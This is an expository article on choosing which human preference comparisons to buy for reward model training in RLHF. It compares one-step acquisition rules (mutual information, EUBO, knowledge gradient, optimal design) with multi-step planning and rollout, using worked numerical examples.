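# Does planning several steps ahead beat one-step rules when choosing human preference comparisons for reward model training?

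## The problem: which comparisons are worth paying for

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives higher scores to responses it predicts people will prefer. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Developers first train the language model to imitate human-written responses. They then show raters pairs of the model's responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

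Raters cost money, and there are far more possible comparisons than anyone can buy. An acquisition rule is a formula for scoring candidate comparisons, and the developer buys the highest-scoring one next. Most rules are myopic, or one-step, meaning that they score a comparison only by the effect of its own answer. A nonmyopic rule also counts the later comparisons that the answer would make worth buying, and its horizon is the number of future comparisons it takes into account. A longer horizon requires more computation, sometimes vastly more, which is justified only if it saves enough comparisons or improves the reward model enough.

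Liu and colleagues discuss an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which the models had to name the South African president. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred its response. Suppose a developer has six responses to this prompt and money for five comparisons. Six responses make 15 pairs, and a thousand prompts with six responses each make 15,000. Many of these pairs aren't worth paying for. Almost anyone could predict the choice between Zuma and Ramaphosa, but a choice between two correct responses, one blunt and one cautious, might teach the reward model something that applies to thousands of other prompts.

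### How rewards turn into answers

To learn anything from a choice, the developer needs an assumption about how choices depend on the hidden rewards. The usual one in RLHF is the Bradley-Terry model. If responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine a reward's absolute level.

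Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and reduce the average loss in small steps over batches of comparisons.

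The main alternative is the probit model, which dominates the literature on planning. It starts from the idea that a rater perceives each reward with some random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

P(a beats b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead (a skewed bell curve), the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The two curves have much the same S shape, and the choice between them is mostly one of mathematical convenience.

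The noise parameter σ sets how reliably an answer reflects the gap in rewards. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) absorbs the √2 into σ, so a gap of 1 gives the better response a 98% chance of being chosen when σ is 0.5, 84% when σ is 1 and 58% when σ is 5. Answers become deterministic as σ shrinks to zero and approach coin flips as it grows without limit. The value of σ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards and σ together leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so researchers often fix σ at 1 and let the data set the scale of the rewards.

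Both formulas assume that answers are independent, given the rewards. This assumption can fail when the same response appears in several comparisons and the rater misjudges it the same way each time. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, simulated this with 80 comparisons between temperatures in a home, where each temperature had the same error in all its comparisons. The model that assumed independent errors fitted the noise, produced the wrong curve and understated its uncertainty. Understating uncertainty is the most harmful of these faults for a rule that chooses comparisons by estimating what remains uncertain.

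### Beliefs about a whole reward function

A fitted network gives each response a single score, with no measure of uncertainty. Deciding which comparison to buy requires such a measure, and the standard tool for this in the literature is the Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Before any answers arrive, it gives each response an expected reward, usually zero, and each pair of responses a covariance. The covariance comes from a kernel, a formula that makes similar responses likely to have similar rewards. Chu and Ghahramani combined this prior with the probit model in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), and most later work on choosing comparisons builds on this model.

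By Bayes' rule, the belief after the answers (the posterior) is proportional to the prior times the probability of each observed answer. Because of the covariances, one answer also changes the estimates for responses that were not in the comparison. For example, suppose responses A, B and C each have expected reward 0 and variance 1. A and B are independent, while C resembles A, with a correlation of 0.5, and has no correlation with B. If a rater prefers A to B and σ is 1 in Wu and Gardner's convention, their formula gives new expected rewards of about +0.46 for A, −0.46 for B and +0.23 for C, even though C was not in the comparison.

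Benavoli and Azzimonti show the same effect on a larger scale. In their example, an imaginary resident, Alice, has a preference curve for home temperature with three peaks, one each for exercise, work and rest. After 19 noise-free comparisons among whole degrees from 10 to 25, the GP's predictions were still inconclusive about whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the predicted probability that she prefers 20 was close to 1, although she had never compared the two.

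The posterior also gives the probability of each answer to a question not yet asked, and planning depends on these forecasts. They come from the same probit formula, with the uncertainty about the gap between the two rewards added to the noise. If the rewards of two responses differ by exactly 1, the better one wins 84% of the time. If the gap is 1 on average but has a variance of 3, the forecast falls to 69%. So a forecast near one half can mean that the responses are about equally good, or that nobody knows which is better. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the first kind of unpredictability remains no matter how many answers are collected. It is therefore worth paying for comparisons only to reduce the second kind.

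If raters gave numerical scores with normally distributed errors, the posterior would be another GP, with exact formulas for its mean and covariance. A comparison produces a lopsided posterior instead. Without noise, the answer "A beats B" rules out every reward function in which B scores higher, which cuts the bell curve off at a straight edge. With noise, those functions remain possible but become less likely the further B scores above A. Under the probit model, the exact posterior is a skew GP, but working with it requires sampling. The Bradley-Terry model has no comparable formula.

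Most researchers therefore approximate the true posterior with a normal distribution. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which finds the single most probable set of rewards and fits a bell curve to the posterior's curvature at that peak. Finding the peak is a convex problem, so any peak the search finds is the highest one. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options rather than the number of comparisons. Variational methods choose the distribution closest to the true posterior from some simple family. Expectation propagation approximates the contribution of each answer in turn. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) say in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that it is more accurate than Laplace but slower, and they chose Laplace for its speed. Twenty years after Chu and Ghahramani, *DT-PBO* (2025) still used the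 Laplace approximation and left the alternatives to future research.

Benavoli and Azzimonti argue that any symmetric approximation to a skewed posterior will be inaccurate, and that sampling does better. Approximation errors are a bigger risk for a multi-step planner than for a one-step rule, because the planner adds imagined answers ("fantasies") to the data and updates the posterior after each one, so errors can accumulate. Wu and Gardner derived an exact formula for the effect of one further answer, but it starts from an already approximate posterior. The expected rewards it predicts almost never match those the approximate method produces after the real answer arrives.

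Scores and comparisons also differ in how the answers affect uncertainty. In a GP with numerical observations and a fixed kernel, the posterior covariance depends on where the observations lie and not on their values. A developer who only wanted to reduce variance could therefore choose every query in advance and would have no reason to change the list after seeing early scores. With comparisons, the curvature in the Laplace approximation depends on the estimated gaps, and so on the answers. Adapting to those answers can help even when the only goal is to reduce uncertainty. Results from problems with numerical observations therefore need some care when applied to comparisons, whether they favor planning or one-step rules.

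The GP setting also differs greatly from that of language models. Bıyık and colleagues assume, for computational reasons, that a few features describe each option. A reward model built on the language model LLaMA 7B computes its score from an internal representation of 4,096 numbers.

### Buying comparisons as a sequential decision

With a posterior in hand, the purchasing problem has a precise form. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, write it as a finite Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty:

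- The state is the set of answers collected so far, which fixes the posterior.
- The action is the pair of options to show next.
- The outcome is one of two answers, with probabilities forecast from the posterior.
- The process ends after a fixed number of rounds.

In their version, the reward for each round is the reduction in posterior variance from its answer. These reductions add up to the starting variance minus the final variance, so only the final state matters. The same is true of any payoff that measures the quality of what the developer knows once the money has run out. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* sets up a related problem in which the system must weigh the effort of asking against the quality of the eventual decision. A fixed budget removes that trade-off and leaves only the question of how to spend the money.

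Let u(D) be the value of stopping with data D, and let p be the forecast probability that a beats b. The one-step value of buying the comparison is the expected gain from its answer alone:

v₁(a, b | D) = p · u(D, a beats b) + (1 − p) · u(D, b beats a) − u(D).

When k purchases remain, the full value adds what the best later purchases would bring after each possible answer:

vₖ(a, b | D) = v₁(a, b | D) + p · max vₖ₋₁(D, a beats b) + (1 − p) · max vₖ₋₁(D, b beats a).

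Each maximum is taken over every pair the developer could buy next. This is the Bellman recursion, adapted to two possible answers. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) gives the form for numerical observations. A myopic rule keeps only v₁. It is right for the last purchase in the budget, but for any earlier purchase it is right only if the missing terms would not change which pair scores highest.

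The number of purchases left can change which comparison is best to buy first. Suppose that a developer must pick one of two responses and currently favours A. There is an 80% chance that B is worse than A by 1.1 and a 20% chance that B is better by 1.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.1 means that a rater picks the better response 75% of the time. One vote for B raises the chance that B is better from 20% to 43%, so A is still the sensible choice, as it is after a vote for A. Since no single answer can alter the decision, v₁ is zero. Two votes for B raise the chance to 69%, and switching to B then gains 0.42 in expected reward. This happens 16% of the time, so with two purchases left the comparison is worth about 0.07. Suppose there is also an unrelated comparison that is worth 0.01 and gives no further information after one answer. A developer following a myopic rule would buy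 that one first, and the one remaining purchase could not provide enough evidence to justify switching to B.

How often real reward functions contain traps of this kind is an empirical question. Using the recursion to avoid them can take a lot of computation. With 15 pairs, two possible answers each and five purchases, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, paths of questions and answers if the developer may repeat a question. With 15,000 pairs, there are about 2 × 10²². The probabilities on every path also come from the developer's current beliefs, so a long plan made with a poor model solves the wrong problem.

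A method counts as nonmyopic only if its horizon goes beyond the next answer, so some rules called "look-ahead" are myopic. One example is the knowledge gradient, which is the expected rise in the best posterior mean after one more answer. Wu and Gardner call it a look-ahead rule because computing it means imagining each answer and updating the posterior, and they also describe it as one-step Bayes optimal. In the recursion it is v₁, with u(D) set to the highest expected reward of any option. It is therefore myopic, and in the example above it gives the comparison between A and B a value of exactly zero. González and colleagues likewise call one of their rules "one-lookahead" and write that nonmyopic versions of it would be intractable.

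### The best option or an accurate reward function

It is still open what u should measure, and the choice matters a lot. If the goal is to find the single best option, u is the reward of the option the developer finally picks, and errors about clearly inferior options don't matter. If the goal is a reward function that is accurate over many options, u might measure how low the total variance is or how well the function predicts people's choices in comparisons that nobody has bought yet.

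The six responses to the South African prompt show how much these goals differ. If raters never err, five comparisons are enough to find the best response, by comparing the winner so far with each remaining response in turn. No method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than ten, because there are 720 possible orders and each answer supplies at most one bit of information. Even a full ranking would not show how large the gaps between responses are, and a reward model has to get those gaps right. Similarly, setting Alice's thermostat requires knowing only the highest of her three peaks, but predicting whether she would take 12 degrees over 14 requires knowing the rest of the curve.

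The difference also determines which comparisons look wasteful. A common one-step approach picks the comparison expected to give the most information about the reward function as a whole. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), which is about recommender systems, objects that often only a small part of that information bears on the recommendation. This objection is serious when choosing one film for one viewer, but much weaker when training a reward model, which will have to score responses that no rater has seen.

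Much of the research on lookahead aims to find the single best option. Jiang and colleagues look for the maximum of an expensive function. González and colleagues, like Wu and Gardner, try to find the optimum with as few comparisons as possible, a task known as preferential Bayesian optimization. Fewer studies pursue the accuracy goal. Bıyık and colleagues use a one-step rule to learn a reward function for a robot arm that plays a variant of mini-golf. Wang and colleagues plan several questions ahead to recover a person's preferences as a whole. This makes their study unusually relevant, though their reward functions are far simpler than a neural network.

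Reward model training is closer to the accuracy goal. Liu and colleagues describe the choice of comparisons in RLHF as a sequential design problem whose purpose is a more accurate reward model under a limited budget. But accuracy is not the only concern, because the last stage of RLHF trains the language model to produce the highest-scoring responses, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. An error that makes a bad response look excellent is thus much worse than an error about which of two bad responses is less bad. A faithful u would put extra weight on the responses that the language model will produce after training, but nobody knows which those are when the comparisons are chosen.

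## One-step rules and what they compute

Every rule in this section computes some version of the one-step value v₁. The rules differ in their choice of u and in how they treat the chance of rater error. Most need only three numbers about a pair (a, b): the expected reward gap m = E[r(a) − r(b)], the variance s² of that gap under the current posterior, and the rater noise σ. In Wu and Gardner's convention for σ, a rater picks a with probability Φ(gap/σ), so the forecast probability that the rater picks a is p = Φ(m/√(s² + σ²)).

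### Mutual information

A developer who wants to know the whole reward function can measure uncertainty by entropy, the spread of a probability distribution in bits, and score each comparison by how much its answer is expected to reduce that entropy. This expected reduction is also called the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. Computing it directly is awkward because the developer would have to update the posterior for each possible answer to every candidate pair. The entropy of a GP is also poorly defined, because a function has infinitely many values.

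Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, got around this by using the symmetry of mutual information. What the answer would reveal about the reward function equals what the reward function would reveal about the answer, so

I = h(p) − E[h(Φ(gap/σ))],

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of an event with probability q, and the expectation runs over the posterior. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the developer already knew the reward function. No imagined updates are necessary.

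The second term keeps the rule from choosing pairs that are merely ambiguous. If the developer knows that two responses are equally good, both terms are 1 and the score is zero. Suppose another pair has a gap of either +2 or −2 with equal probability, and σ is 1. The forecast is again 50%, but either reward function would predict the answer with 98% confidence, so the score is 0.84 bits. A rule that used only the first term, known as maximum entropy sampling, would rank the two pairs equally. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this rule works when numerical observations have the same noise everywhere, because the second term is then constant. With yes-or-no answers, it can keep choosing points where the outcome is random and nothing remains to be learned.

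For a normal posterior, the first term is exact and the second has a close approximation:

E[h] ≈ Cσ / √(s² + C²σ²) · exp(−m² / (2(s² + C²σ²))), with C² = π ln 2 / 2 ≈ 1.09.

The approximation is off by at most 0.27%. Bıyık and colleagues use the same formula for their robot and show that comparing an option with itself scores zero, the lowest possible value. An older rule, which maximizes the volume of reward functions that an answer rules out, could select such a comparison. They also tested mutual information on ten people, each of whom answered 15 questions chosen by mutual information and 15 chosen at random. The reward functions learned from the mutual information questions predicted 74% of held-out choices, compared with 62% for those learned from the random questions, though the test had only five questions per person.

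The rule's choice of pair depends on how noisy the raters are. If raters never err, the second term is zero and the best pair is the one whose forecast is closest to 50%. As noise becomes much larger than all the gaps, every score shrinks toward zero and the ranking approaches a ranking by s² alone.

### Variance of the choice probability

A simpler score needs only a set of plausible reward functions, such as posterior samples or separately trained networks. Each function gives a probability that a beats b, and the score is the variance of those probabilities. Like mutual information, it is zero when every function gives 50% and large when the functions give confident but opposite predictions.

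The two scores are close relatives. Expanding h around the average forecast gives, roughly,

I ≈ Var(choice probability) / (2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)).

The rules mostly agree, except that mutual information scores a pair higher when the forecast is lopsided, because a small disagreement about a nearly certain answer is more informative than the same disagreement about a 50/50 one.

The variance of the choice probability is easy to confuse with the variance of the reward gap, which Liu and colleagues list among the common scores for RLHF. Suppose half of the samples put the gap at 5 and half put it at 10. The gap has a variance of 6.25, but with σ at 1 every sample predicts the same answer with near certainty, so we would learn almost nothing from asking for the comparison. The variance of the choice probability is close to zero in this case. It also takes little compute, which makes it a practical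 candidate for neural reward models.

### Optimal design, and an objection to it

Statisticians have a much older approach, which starts from a linear reward model. Each response has a vector of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of a and b. Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues show, one comparison contributes

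w · z zᵀ, with w = p(1 − p),

to the Fisher information matrix H, where p is the choice probability at the current estimate of the weights. The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, and zᵀH⁻¹z is the variance s² of the gap. A comparison is therefore informative when the features of the two responses differ a lot and the answer is not a foregone conclusion.

D-optimal design chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of H, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + w·s², so the greedy version picks the pair with the largest w·s². G-optimal design minimizes the largest s² over all pairs. A similar greedy rule picks the pair whose confidence interval is currently widest.

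Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria depend on the widths of confidence intervals and ignore where the intervals lie. An interval for the gap that runs from 1 to 5 is wide but leaves no real doubt about which response is better, whereas a narrower interval from −0.5 to 0.7 includes zero, so either response could be better. A developer who wants to predict the winner of every pair should spend money on the pair with the narrower interval.

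They turn this into a greedy rule that chooses the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty", which is the half-width of the pair's interval minus the absolute value of its estimated gap. This is how much the half-width would have to shrink for the interval to exclude zero. In the two examples it is −1 and 0.5. The rule stops choosing a pair once this value falls below zero.

A constructed case shows how many comparisons this can save. There are d pairs, each with its own feature, so an answer about one reveals nothing about the others. The true gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. A width-based rule spreads its comparisons almost evenly and keeps querying the easy pairs until the hard one is settled. Zhao and Jun prove that it needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons, while their rule needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these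 are 10,000 and 200.

They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee. If the true gaps were known, a good allocation would minimize the largest ratio of interval width to true gap. The algorithm approaches this allocation in rounds. In each round it estimates the gaps, drops pairs that look settled and estimates the rest more precisely. Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term in the number of comparisons it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any equally reliable method. That factor depends on the largest gap, and is about 19 when the largest gap is 5. The confidence bound in the proof requires comparisons chosen without looking at earlier answers, so at the end the algorithm has to collect its entire list of comparisons again.

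The objection is convincing if only the winner matters, but a reward model also has to get the sizes of the reward gaps right, because they determine how strongly the language model moves toward one response over another. An interval from 1 to 5 therefore leaves plenty to learn. In the constructed case, most comparisons after the first d go to deciding between two responses whose rewards differ by ε, so choosing the wrong one loses only ε in reward.

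The experiments support the greedy rule, with some limits. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They took features from a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained only a linear layer on top. They collected 50 comparisons at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four active baselines. D-optimal design started well and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the answers, although their formula for it weights each pair by a choice probability estimated from those answers.

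Each reward model then picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule came out ahead of all five baselines at three budgets, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than over some other baselines, and some confidence intervals included zero.

The synthetic test of the elaborate algorithm used 100 pairs, 40 of them with very small gaps. At about 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm had determined the winner in more pairs than any baseline. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the other methods because it used its comparisons on the hard pairs, which all varied along one shared direction, and gathered little information about the others. But 20,000 comparisons is an average of 200 per pair, which is very different from ordinary RLHF data, and the test measured almost exactly what the algorithm optimizes.

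### The expected utility of the better option

When the aim is to find the best option, a much simpler formula is available. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, introduced EUBO, the expected utility of the best option:

EUBO(a, b) = E[max(r(a), r(b))].

For a normal posterior, this equals μ(b) + mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where μ is the posterior mean and φ is the standard normal density. The score is high when both options are promising and it is unclear which is better. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended the score to questions with more than two options.

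The justification is that EUBO finds the same pair as the knowledge gradient when raters never err. Let V(a, b) be the expected reward of the option that the developer would choose after seeing the answer. Subtracting the best current mean from V gives the knowledge gradient, and since that mean is the same for every pair, both rank pairs identically. The argument has two steps:

- After a noiseless answer, the developer can always choose the winner, whose expected reward is EUBO(a, b). So V(a, b) is at least EUBO(a, b) for every pair.
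- Let x₊ be the developer's choice if a wins and x₋ the choice if b wins. The developer ends up with one of these two options, so V(a, b) cannot exceed the expected reward of the better one, which is EUBO(x₊, x₋).

The maximum values of V and EUBO are therefore equal, and any pair that maximizes EUBO also maximizes V. The two values can differ for other pairs. EUBO is easier to compute because it doesn't require imagining each possible answer and then searching over all the options.

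With noisy answers, the developer sometimes chooses the worse option by mistake. The expected loss is the gap between the two rewards times the chance of an error. It stays bounded because errors matter little when the gap is small and are rare when it is large. Lin and colleagues show that the pair with the highest EUBO falls short of the best noiseless value by at most 0.43 times the standard deviation of the error on each reward, or about 0.30σ in Wu and Gardner's convention. Astudillo and colleagues prove a similar bound for logistic answers. These bounds grow with σ, so they guarantee little unless σ is small relative to the possible gains.

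EUBO also avoids a mistake that comes from applying rules designed for numerical scores to comparisons. The expected improvement rule values options by how much they are expected to exceed the best one found so far. Once the developer knows that best option's reward well, measuring it again would yield no improvement, so the rule leaves it out of later queries. But raters can only judge a new option against another option, and the best one so far is often the most useful one to compare against. Astudillo and colleagues construct a problem in which expected improvement's gap to the best option never shrinks to zero, however many comparisons the developer collects. They show that EUBO's gap does, under certain regularity conditions.

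### The exact knowledge gradient

EUBO assumes that the next answer is perfectly reliable. Researchers used approximations like this because the posterior after a real answer is skewed, which seemed to rule out an exact formula. Wu and Gardner found an exact formula that takes four steps.

**Rewrite the answer as an inequality.** Draw ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The probability that r(a) − r(b) + ε is at least zero is Φ((r(a) − r(b))/σ), exactly the probit probability that a wins. So learning that a won is equivalent to learning that

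u = r(a) − r(b) + ε ≥ 0.

Under the current normal posterior, u is normal with mean m and variance s² + σ². For any option x, the reward r(x) and u are jointly normal, with covariance c(x) = Cov(r(x), r(a) − r(b)). The noise is independent of the rewards, so it doesn't affect this covariance.

If the developer could see u itself, the belief about r(x) would stay normal. But the developer knows only that u is at least zero, so the belief is a mixture of the normal beliefs for each possible value of u. This mixture is an extended skew normal distribution, a bell curve with one side pushed down.

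**Take the mean.** Given u, the expected reward of x is μ(x) + c(x)(u − m)/(s² + σ²), a straight line in u. It is therefore enough to know the average of u over its positive values, which is m + √(s² + σ²)·φ(τ)/Φ(τ), with τ = m/√(s² + σ²). Substituting gives

E[r(x) | a wins] = μ(x) + (φ(τ)/Φ(τ)) · c(x)/√(s² + σ²).

If b wins, the plus sign becomes a minus and Φ(τ) becomes Φ(−τ). The knowledge gradient weights the highest posterior mean after each answer by the probability of that answer, and subtracts the highest mean now:

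KG(a, b) = Φ(τ) · max E[r(x) | a wins] + Φ(−τ) · max E[r(x) | b wins] − max μ(x).

The knowledge gradient is easier to compute for comparisons than for numerical scores. A comparison has only two possible answers, whereas a score can take infinitely many values, so the knowledge gradient for scores usually has to be approximated. If the options form a continuous range, the developer can search jointly for the pair to compare and the best option after each answer.

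When σ is zero, the knowledge gradient chooses the same pair as EUBO. With noise, the two rules can behave quite differently. On a two-dimensional test function with several peaks, Wu and Gardner found that EUBO's pairs drew together near the estimated maximum, while the knowledge gradient chose pairs spread around it. If the rater might err, comparing two nearly identical options reveals little, and a more distant pair shows which way the function slopes. EUBO finished slightly closer to the optimum, 0.0182 away against 0.0191, but the knowledge gradient assumed σ = 1 even though the simulated rater never erred. In their benchmarks with noisy answers, the knowledge gradient often did better.

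### Three options, scored by every rule

Suppose a developer has three responses. A is a solid answer, B is a variation on A, and C takes an unfamiliar approach. Their rewards have means of 3, 2.8 and 0 and variances of 1, 2 and 8. The rewards of A and B have a covariance of 1, and C's reward is independent of both. The rater noise σ is 1.

Take the comparison between A and C. The expected gap is 3, its variance is 1 + 8 = 9, and τ is 3/√10 = 0.95, so A wins with probability 83%. If A wins, its expected reward rises to 3.10 and it remains the best choice. If C wins, C rises from 0 to 3.75, A falls to 2.53, and B falls with it to 2.33. The knowledge gradient is 0.83 × 3.10 + 0.17 × 3.75 − 3 = 0.21. The same calculations for the other pairs and rules give:

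| Pair | Expected gap | Gap variance | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of choice probability | EUBO | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.082 | **3.31** | 0.19 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.097 | 3.25 | **0.21** |
| B and C | 2.8 | 10 | **0.50** | **0.112** | 3.13 | 0.16 |

Mutual information, EUBO and the knowledge gradient each rank a different pair first. Mutual information ranks B and C first because their gap is the most uncertain, and its score doesn't depend on A being the current favorite. The knowledge gradient's score depends heavily on that, because the developer still chooses A if B beats C, and only a win for C would change the decision. EUBO ranks A and B first because they are the two strongest candidates. The knowledge gradient gives that pair a lower score because the typical gap between them is no larger than the noise,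 so a single vote is weak evidence.

Without noise (σ = 0), all three rules rank A and B first. Mutual information is 0.98 bits for A and B, 0.70 for B and C, and 0.63 for A and C, and the knowledge gradient for A and B is 0.31. At σ = 0.5, the knowledge gradient still agrees with EUBO. At σ = 5, it is exactly zero for all three pairs because no single answer could move A out of first place, while mutual information still ranks B and C first. EUBO's ranking is the same at every noise level because, once the posterior is fixed, its formula does not include σ.

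In the table, the EUBO for A and B is 3.31, which exceeds the exact knowledge gradient of 3.19 before subtracting the current best mean of 3. EUBO is therefore not a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when answers are noisy, contrary to Wu and Gardner's description. The bound of Lin and colleagues does hold, but it is loose at this noise level. It guarantees a gain of only 0.004 from EUBO's chosen pair, while the actual gain is 0.19.

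The design criteria also disagree about which pair to compare first. Choosing the pair with the widest interval selects B and C. D-optimal design, with its weights computed at the expected rewards and adapted to the probit model, ranks A and B first. At an estimated gap of 3, a rater would almost never err, so the formula treats the answer as known. Mutual information averages over the posterior, which allows for the real possibility that the gap is much smaller or even reversed. The ranking under Zhao and Jun's criterion, remaining uncertainty, depends on how cautious the developer is. B and C come first with intervals of two standard deviations on each side, and A and B come first with one.

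A multi-step planner that beats the knowledge gradient under heavy noise may have no advantage over a one-step rule that needs less computation, if that rule's objective or assumptions happen to compensate for its short horizon. In the earlier trap example, the knowledge gradient was zero, but two other one-step rules would give the comparison a positive value. EUBO would give it a gain of 0.22, because it assumes that one answer reveals the better option, and mutual information would give it 0.12 bits.

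### Choosing what to be accurate about

Mutual information gives a parameter that affects a few responses the same weight as one that affects them all. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer specify a measure f of how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. The rule then chooses the comparison after which two reward functions drawn at random from the updated posterior would, on average, be most similar. It needs samples only from the current posterior, because it reweights each pair of samples by how well they predict each possible answer. Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior density.

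One of their measures is whether two reward functions predict the same choices on a chosen set of comparisons, and another is whether they rank a set of behaviors the same way. The sets can come from the setting where the reward function will be used.

In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues learned rewards that were weighted sums of features such as sentiment and readability. They asked simulated raters about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, then tested the learned rewards on a philosophy forum. Rules built on either measure beat mutual information, which did not account for the change of forum.

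Unexpectedly, the rule for predicting choices did worse than the rule for matching rankings on the ranking measure when there were few answers, but eventually beat it. Ellis and colleagues chose one comparison at a time because they considered planning over the whole series of questions intractable. They suggest that this greedy selection may explain the result, or that some measures suit some domains better.

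## How several steps are planned, and what the planning costs

Ellis and colleagues were right that an exact plan for a long series of comparisons is infeasible, but a developer can use an approximate plan to look past the next answer. Every practical planner drops some part of the Bellman recursion, and the part it drops determines which mistakes it can still make.

Suppose a developer has 64 prompts with 16 responses each. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has 120 pairs and there are 7,680 possible comparisons in total. A one-step rule scores all 7,680 each time it chooses a comparison.

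### The full tree of imagined answers

The direct way to plan two purchases is to carry out the recursion as written:

1. Take a candidate pair and forecast the probability of each answer.
2. Add one imagined answer to the data and update the posterior.
3. Score every pair under the new posterior with the one-step rule and keep the highest score.
4. Do the same for the other answer, weight the two results by their probabilities, and add the candidate's own one-step value.

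Planning two steps ahead with 7,680 first pairs, two possible answers and 7,680 second pairs takes about 118 million scores. Planning a third comparison multiplies that by 15,360, to about 1.8 trillion. At a million scores a second, the one-step rule takes less than a hundredth of a second, two steps take about two minutes and three steps take about three weeks.

Planning ahead is much easier with preference comparisons because each has only two possible answers. For numerical observations, Jiang and colleagues had to pick a few values to stand for the rest: ten after the first observation, five after the second and three after the third. Their four-step tree therefore has 1 + 10 + 50 + 150 = 211 points to choose, and it is still an approximation. A tree for four comparisons has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pairs to choose and covers every possible series of answers. For h comparisons there are 2^h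 such series, which is only 1,024 for ten comparisons.

Choosing the pair takes most of the computation. If any two of n options can form a pair, there are n(n − 1)/2 candidates at every node. Doubling the number of options makes a one-step search about four times as long and an exhaustive two-step search about 16 times as long.

The search would be smaller if answers about one prompt revealed nothing about the others. An imagined answer would then change the scores of only 120 pairs, and 1.8 million scores would be enough. But reward models are meant to generalize between prompts. Alternatively, the developer could plan only for the 100 first pairs with the best one-step scores, which takes 1.5 million scores. This is risky if the one-step scores come from the knowledge gradient, which was zero for the crucial comparison in the earlier example where a switch from A to B took two votes. Mutual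 information gave that comparison a positive score and could keep it on the shortlist.

### Rollout: simulating a simple rule

Rollout searches thoroughly over only the first pair to compare, and assumes that the developer will choose later pairs by a simple rule, called the base rule. To value a first pair, the planner simulates an answer, updates the posterior, uses the base rule to choose the next pair, and repeats these steps until the horizon. It then averages the final value over many simulated futures.

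Rollout is attractive because it is guaranteed to do at least as well as its base rule on average, as long as the base rule would make the same later choices if restarted partway through (Lee, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization*). Rules that pick the highest-scoring candidate meet this condition if they break ties consistently. However, the average is over futures drawn from the model, so the guarantee does not cover cases where the model is wrong.

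With two purchases left and a base rule that maximizes v₁, rollout is the same as the full tree, because the best last purchase is a one-step choice. Rollout starts to need fewer scores than the full tree when three purchases are left. In the running example, it then needs 354 million scores, about 5,000 times fewer than the full tree.

Rollout can miss plans that its base rule misses. Suppose the chance that B is better is 8% instead of 20%, so that switching to B requires three votes for it in a row. With three purchases left, planning for this possibility is worth about 0.02, twice as much as the unrelated comparison. But after one simulated vote for B, the knowledge gradient of another vote is still zero. A rollout that uses the knowledge gradient as its base rule therefore selects the unrelated comparison next and never reaches the third vote, which a full tree would find.

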